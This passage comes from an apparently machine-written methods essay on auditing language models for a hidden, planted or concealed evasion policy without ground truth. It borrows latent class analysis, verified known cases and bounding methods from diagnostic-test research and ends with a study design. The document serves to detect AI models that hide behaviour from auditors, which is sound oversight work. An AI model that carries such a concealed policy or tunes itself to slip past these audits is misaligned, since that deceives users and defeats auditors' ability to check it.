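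An analysis that allowed for dependence between the right pairs of tests was generally much less biased than one that assumed independence. But with 2,000 patients in the tuberculosis setting, even a model with the same form as the process that generated the data overestimated the sensitivities of two tests by about seven percentage points. The bias shrank with 5,000 patients. In one setting where the data came from a covariance model instead, the bias grew as the sample increased from 2,000 to 5,000.

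Analysts often don't know which tests are dependent, so Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried a model with a term for every pair of tests, using shrinkage priors that pull unneeded terms towards zero. The following results are for 2,000 patients. A pair counts as included if the 95% interval for its term excluded zero.

| Setting | Truly dependent pairs included | Other pairs included |
|---|---|---|
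| HIV (one dependent pair) | 100% | 13–17% |
| Visceral leishmaniasis (two separate pairs) | 52–56% | 1–2% |
| Childhood tuberculosis (six pairs) | 46–54% | 2–4% |
| Six pairs in each of two classes | 13–15% | about 1% |

In the first three settings, the method was given the helpful information that only infected patients had dependent results. In the last setting, it was not given this information, and 22% of the fits failed to converge. The estimates could still be reasonable when the method missed some pairs, because shrinking a term doesn't remove it.

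Log-linear models are quick to fit. In one comparison, a log-linear model with the right pairs took 1.3 seconds, while a hidden-trait model took about 51 minutes. The main obstacle for an audit is that nobody has 2,000 language models to test. Prompts are easier to supply, but if 40 models serve as raters, they form 780 pairs, which would need 1,560 terms across two classes.

### Extra classes and groups of tests

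Another remedy is to divide the subjects more finely. Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model adds two groups that every test gets right, such as patients with an obvious infection. If a share η of diseased patients are obvious cases and a test catches a share w of the rest, its sensitivity is

η + (1 − η)w

With η = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.90, as in the hidden-trait example, but the tests agree for a different reason.

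The choice between such explanations can change the estimates a lot. Erosheva and Joutard fitted several models to the results of six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. The estimated sensitivity of one test was 0.84 in the model that assumed independent errors, 0.75 in the model with a hidden trait and 0.86 in the model with obvious cases. The last two models fitted almost equally well on one measure (48.6 and 48.7), but another measure favoured the hidden trait. Erosheva and Joutard repeat Albert and Dodd's advice to report the range of estimates from several models.

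In the running example, the natural extra class is the cautious clean models. Identifying three classes would take five two-way tests.

Grouping the tests can make the model simpler. In 2016, Jaffe and colleagues extended their earlier work on classifiers without labelled data by adding a layer of hidden variables between the true class and the classifiers. Classifiers in the same group depend on the same hidden variable, so they agree more with each other than with those in other groups, which lets the analyst find the groups. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, apply the same idea to medicine, where tests with different biological bases measure different things, each an imperfect sign of the disease.

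This explains why the running example has so many solutions. A and B both measure something like evasiveness, and C measures missing facts, so the auditor has only two measurements of the policy in one population, which are never enough. Even ten more tests of evasiveness wouldn't help, because the auditor needs at least one test from a third group.

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn proposed a related method for crowd workers in 2019. It splits each true class of items into subtypes and lets each worker's error rates differ between subtypes. This could suit an audit with models as raters. In the earlier example, the 20 prompts on the policy's topic could form their own subtype, so the method would no longer average the carriers' high decline rate on those prompts with their rate on the other 380. But a quirk shared by one model family could also create a subtype, so the auditor would still have to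 read the prompts.

### A few models of known status

Finding out whether some of the models carry the policy can help more than any of these additions. A model of unknown status contributes p·a + (1 − p)·b to the likelihood, where p is the proportion of carriers, a is the probability of the model's observed results if it is a carrier, and b is their probability if it is clean. A known carrier contributes only p·a, and a known clean model contributes only (1 − p)·b. The analyst fits the known and unknown cases together.

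According to the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd proposed "semi-latent" models of this kind in follow-up work, which found that a small verified percentage was enough. Their simulations gave all six tests the same error rates. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, repeated the simulations for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with tests of unequal accuracy and a range of prevalences. They concluded that latent class models fit poorly where the infection is rare, and that known cases are necessary there. The same would apply to an audit for a rare policy.

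Verifying a few models can narrow the estimate of prevalence. In the running example, the 175 models that A and B flag and C clears could all be carriers or all be clean, depending on the assumed dependence. Suppose the auditor establishes the truth about 20 of them chosen at random, fewer than 1% of the 2,500 models, and finds 13 carriers. The share of carriers among the 175 is then probably between 41% and 85%. If the errors that A and B share are all false alarms, this narrows the range for the prevalence from 11–25% to 17–23%.

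The auditor may use the test results to choose which models to verify, as here, provided the analysis also includes the unverified models. Verifying only flagged models and counting errors among them would greatly overestimate the tests' sensitivity, because carriers that the tests missed would not be counted.

### Planted policies as known cases

It is hard to find out whether a commercial model carries a hidden policy, but an auditor can make pairs of reference models for which the answer is known. One model in each pair would be trained to follow a policy, and its clean twin would be trained in the same way on frank answers. The twin controls for the effects of fine-tuning, which Arbabi and Kerschbaum's experiment did not do. By running every test on both models, the auditor can directly measure the tests' error rates and how often they err together.

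Measuring shared errors takes many reference models. With 100 clean models, A and B would both flag only 3.5 on average, and the standard error of their covariance would be about 0.016, just small enough to distinguish a covariance of 0.03 from zero.

A serious objection is that tests may catch planted policies more or less easily than real ones. Albert and Dodd's result doesn't automatically carry over, because they verified a sample of the subjects they were studying, whereas planted models come from a different population. Medicine has a similar problem with laboratory samples that researchers prepare themselves. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, says results from such samples may give some information about how a test will perform on patients.

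Suppose that, in the original invented example with independent errors, planted models make all three tests look twice as sensitive as they are to real policies. If the prevalence is still 20%, the probability of being a carrier falls from 99% to 95% for a model that every test flags, and rises from 0.8% to 8% for a model that every test clears. The objection is therefore strongest against using planted models to declare commercial models clean. It is weaker against using them to find that two tests raise the same false alarms, because that requires only that the clean reference models be as varied as clean commercial ones.

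### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

An auditor can also report a range without assuming any form of dependence. Obradović derives the narrowest possible range for a new test's error rates when the reference test is imperfect but its error rates are known.

Suppose a reference test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 100 of 200 language models. Since

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

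half of the models are carriers. The reference test must have flagged 90 carriers and 10 clean models, and missed 10 carriers. A new test flags 90 of the 100 models that the reference test flagged and 10 of the 100 that it cleared.

At best, the new test flags the 90 carriers that the reference test caught and the 10 that it missed, so the new test is perfect. At worst, the new test flags all 10 of the reference test's false alarms, only 80 of the carriers that the reference test caught, and 10 clean models that the reference test correctly cleared. The new test's sensitivity and specificity are then both 80%. Testing more models can't narrow this range.

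An assumption about how the tests work can narrow the range. Obradović considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test is wrong about a subject, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. The upper limit then falls from 100% to 90%. The assumption might be reasonable for two audit tests that use similar judge models. Vacek argued that it might also hold for the two tuberculosis skin tests that Hui and Walter treated as independent.

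These ranges can be informative. Obradović applied the method to a widely used rapid COVID-19 test and found that the share of infections it misses might be up to 3.17 times the frequently cited figure for people with symptoms, and up to 4.59 times the figure for people without them.

The method doesn't need exact error rates for the reference test. Suppose results from planted models suggest that test A's sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.90 and its false-positive rate is between 0.02 and 0.08. If A flags 20% of the models, the prevalence must be between 15% and 31%. This range depends on only one test, so shared errors can't affect it. But if the auditor knows nothing about any test's error rates and allows any kind of dependence, every prevalence is possible. The lower bound on shared errors derived from contradictory claims avoids this problem, but it applies only to questions with a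 factual answer.

### A study design

An audit of 40 commercial models for evasion on Chinese politics could combine several of these remedies. It would start with tests that rely on different kinds of evidence, so that no single innocent trait can trigger them all.

| Audit test | What counts as positive | Innocent trait that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checklist | A judge model finds that replies omit specific documented facts | Brevity |
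| Interview | An AI agent questions the model and identifies the policy | Readiness to agree with suggestions |
| Matched requests | An automatic count finds more refusals about China than about other countries | Thin training data on China |
| Forced choice | The model rejects documented events when choosing between fixed answers | Poor factual knowledge |

The checklist and the interview both rely on language models' judgement, so the auditor should treat them as one group. The matched requests and the forced choice need no judge, and each forms its own group, which makes three in total. These last two tests could still react to gaps in a model's knowledge of China, so the auditor should also ask about uncontroversial Chinese topics. Okkaoglu and colleagues recommended in 2024 that analysts ideally use their knowledge of how the tests work to specify in advance which ones are dependent,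 and the auditor should write these groups down before seeing any results.

Next, the auditor would sort the 40 models into families, using public information and the wrong answers the models share on unrelated questions. Members of a family may differ in whether they carry the policy, so the auditor shouldn't force them into the same class. To calculate the uncertainty, however, the auditor should resample whole families instead of single models.

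The known cases could come from six open models, each with ten versions that carry a planted policy and ten matching versions without one. The planted versions should vary in strength and method, including fine-tuning, system prompts and filters. Some of the versions without a planted policy should be unusually brief or cautious on every subject. Versions of the same open model will tend to behave alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 60 planted versions provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error for a sensitivity of 0.80 is about nine percentage points. The auditor could leave out one open model at a time and check whether the error rates estimated from the other five hold for it.

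With only 40 commercial models, most of the information about error rates and covariances would come from the reference models. The commercial results would mainly help estimate the prevalence and each model's probability of being a carrier.

Finally, the auditor would repeat the analysis assuming, in turn, independent errors, covariances within the judge-based group, a hidden trait, and an extra class of cautious models. Each version should also allow for lower sensitivity to real policies than to planted ones. The auditor would report the full range of probabilities for each model. In the running example, a model that all three tests flag has a probability of being a carrier between 0.89 and 1.00 under each of the four explanations of the counts. For a model that only A and B flag, the range is 0 to 1. The auditor could reasonably call the first model a probable carrier but would have to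 leave the second undecided.
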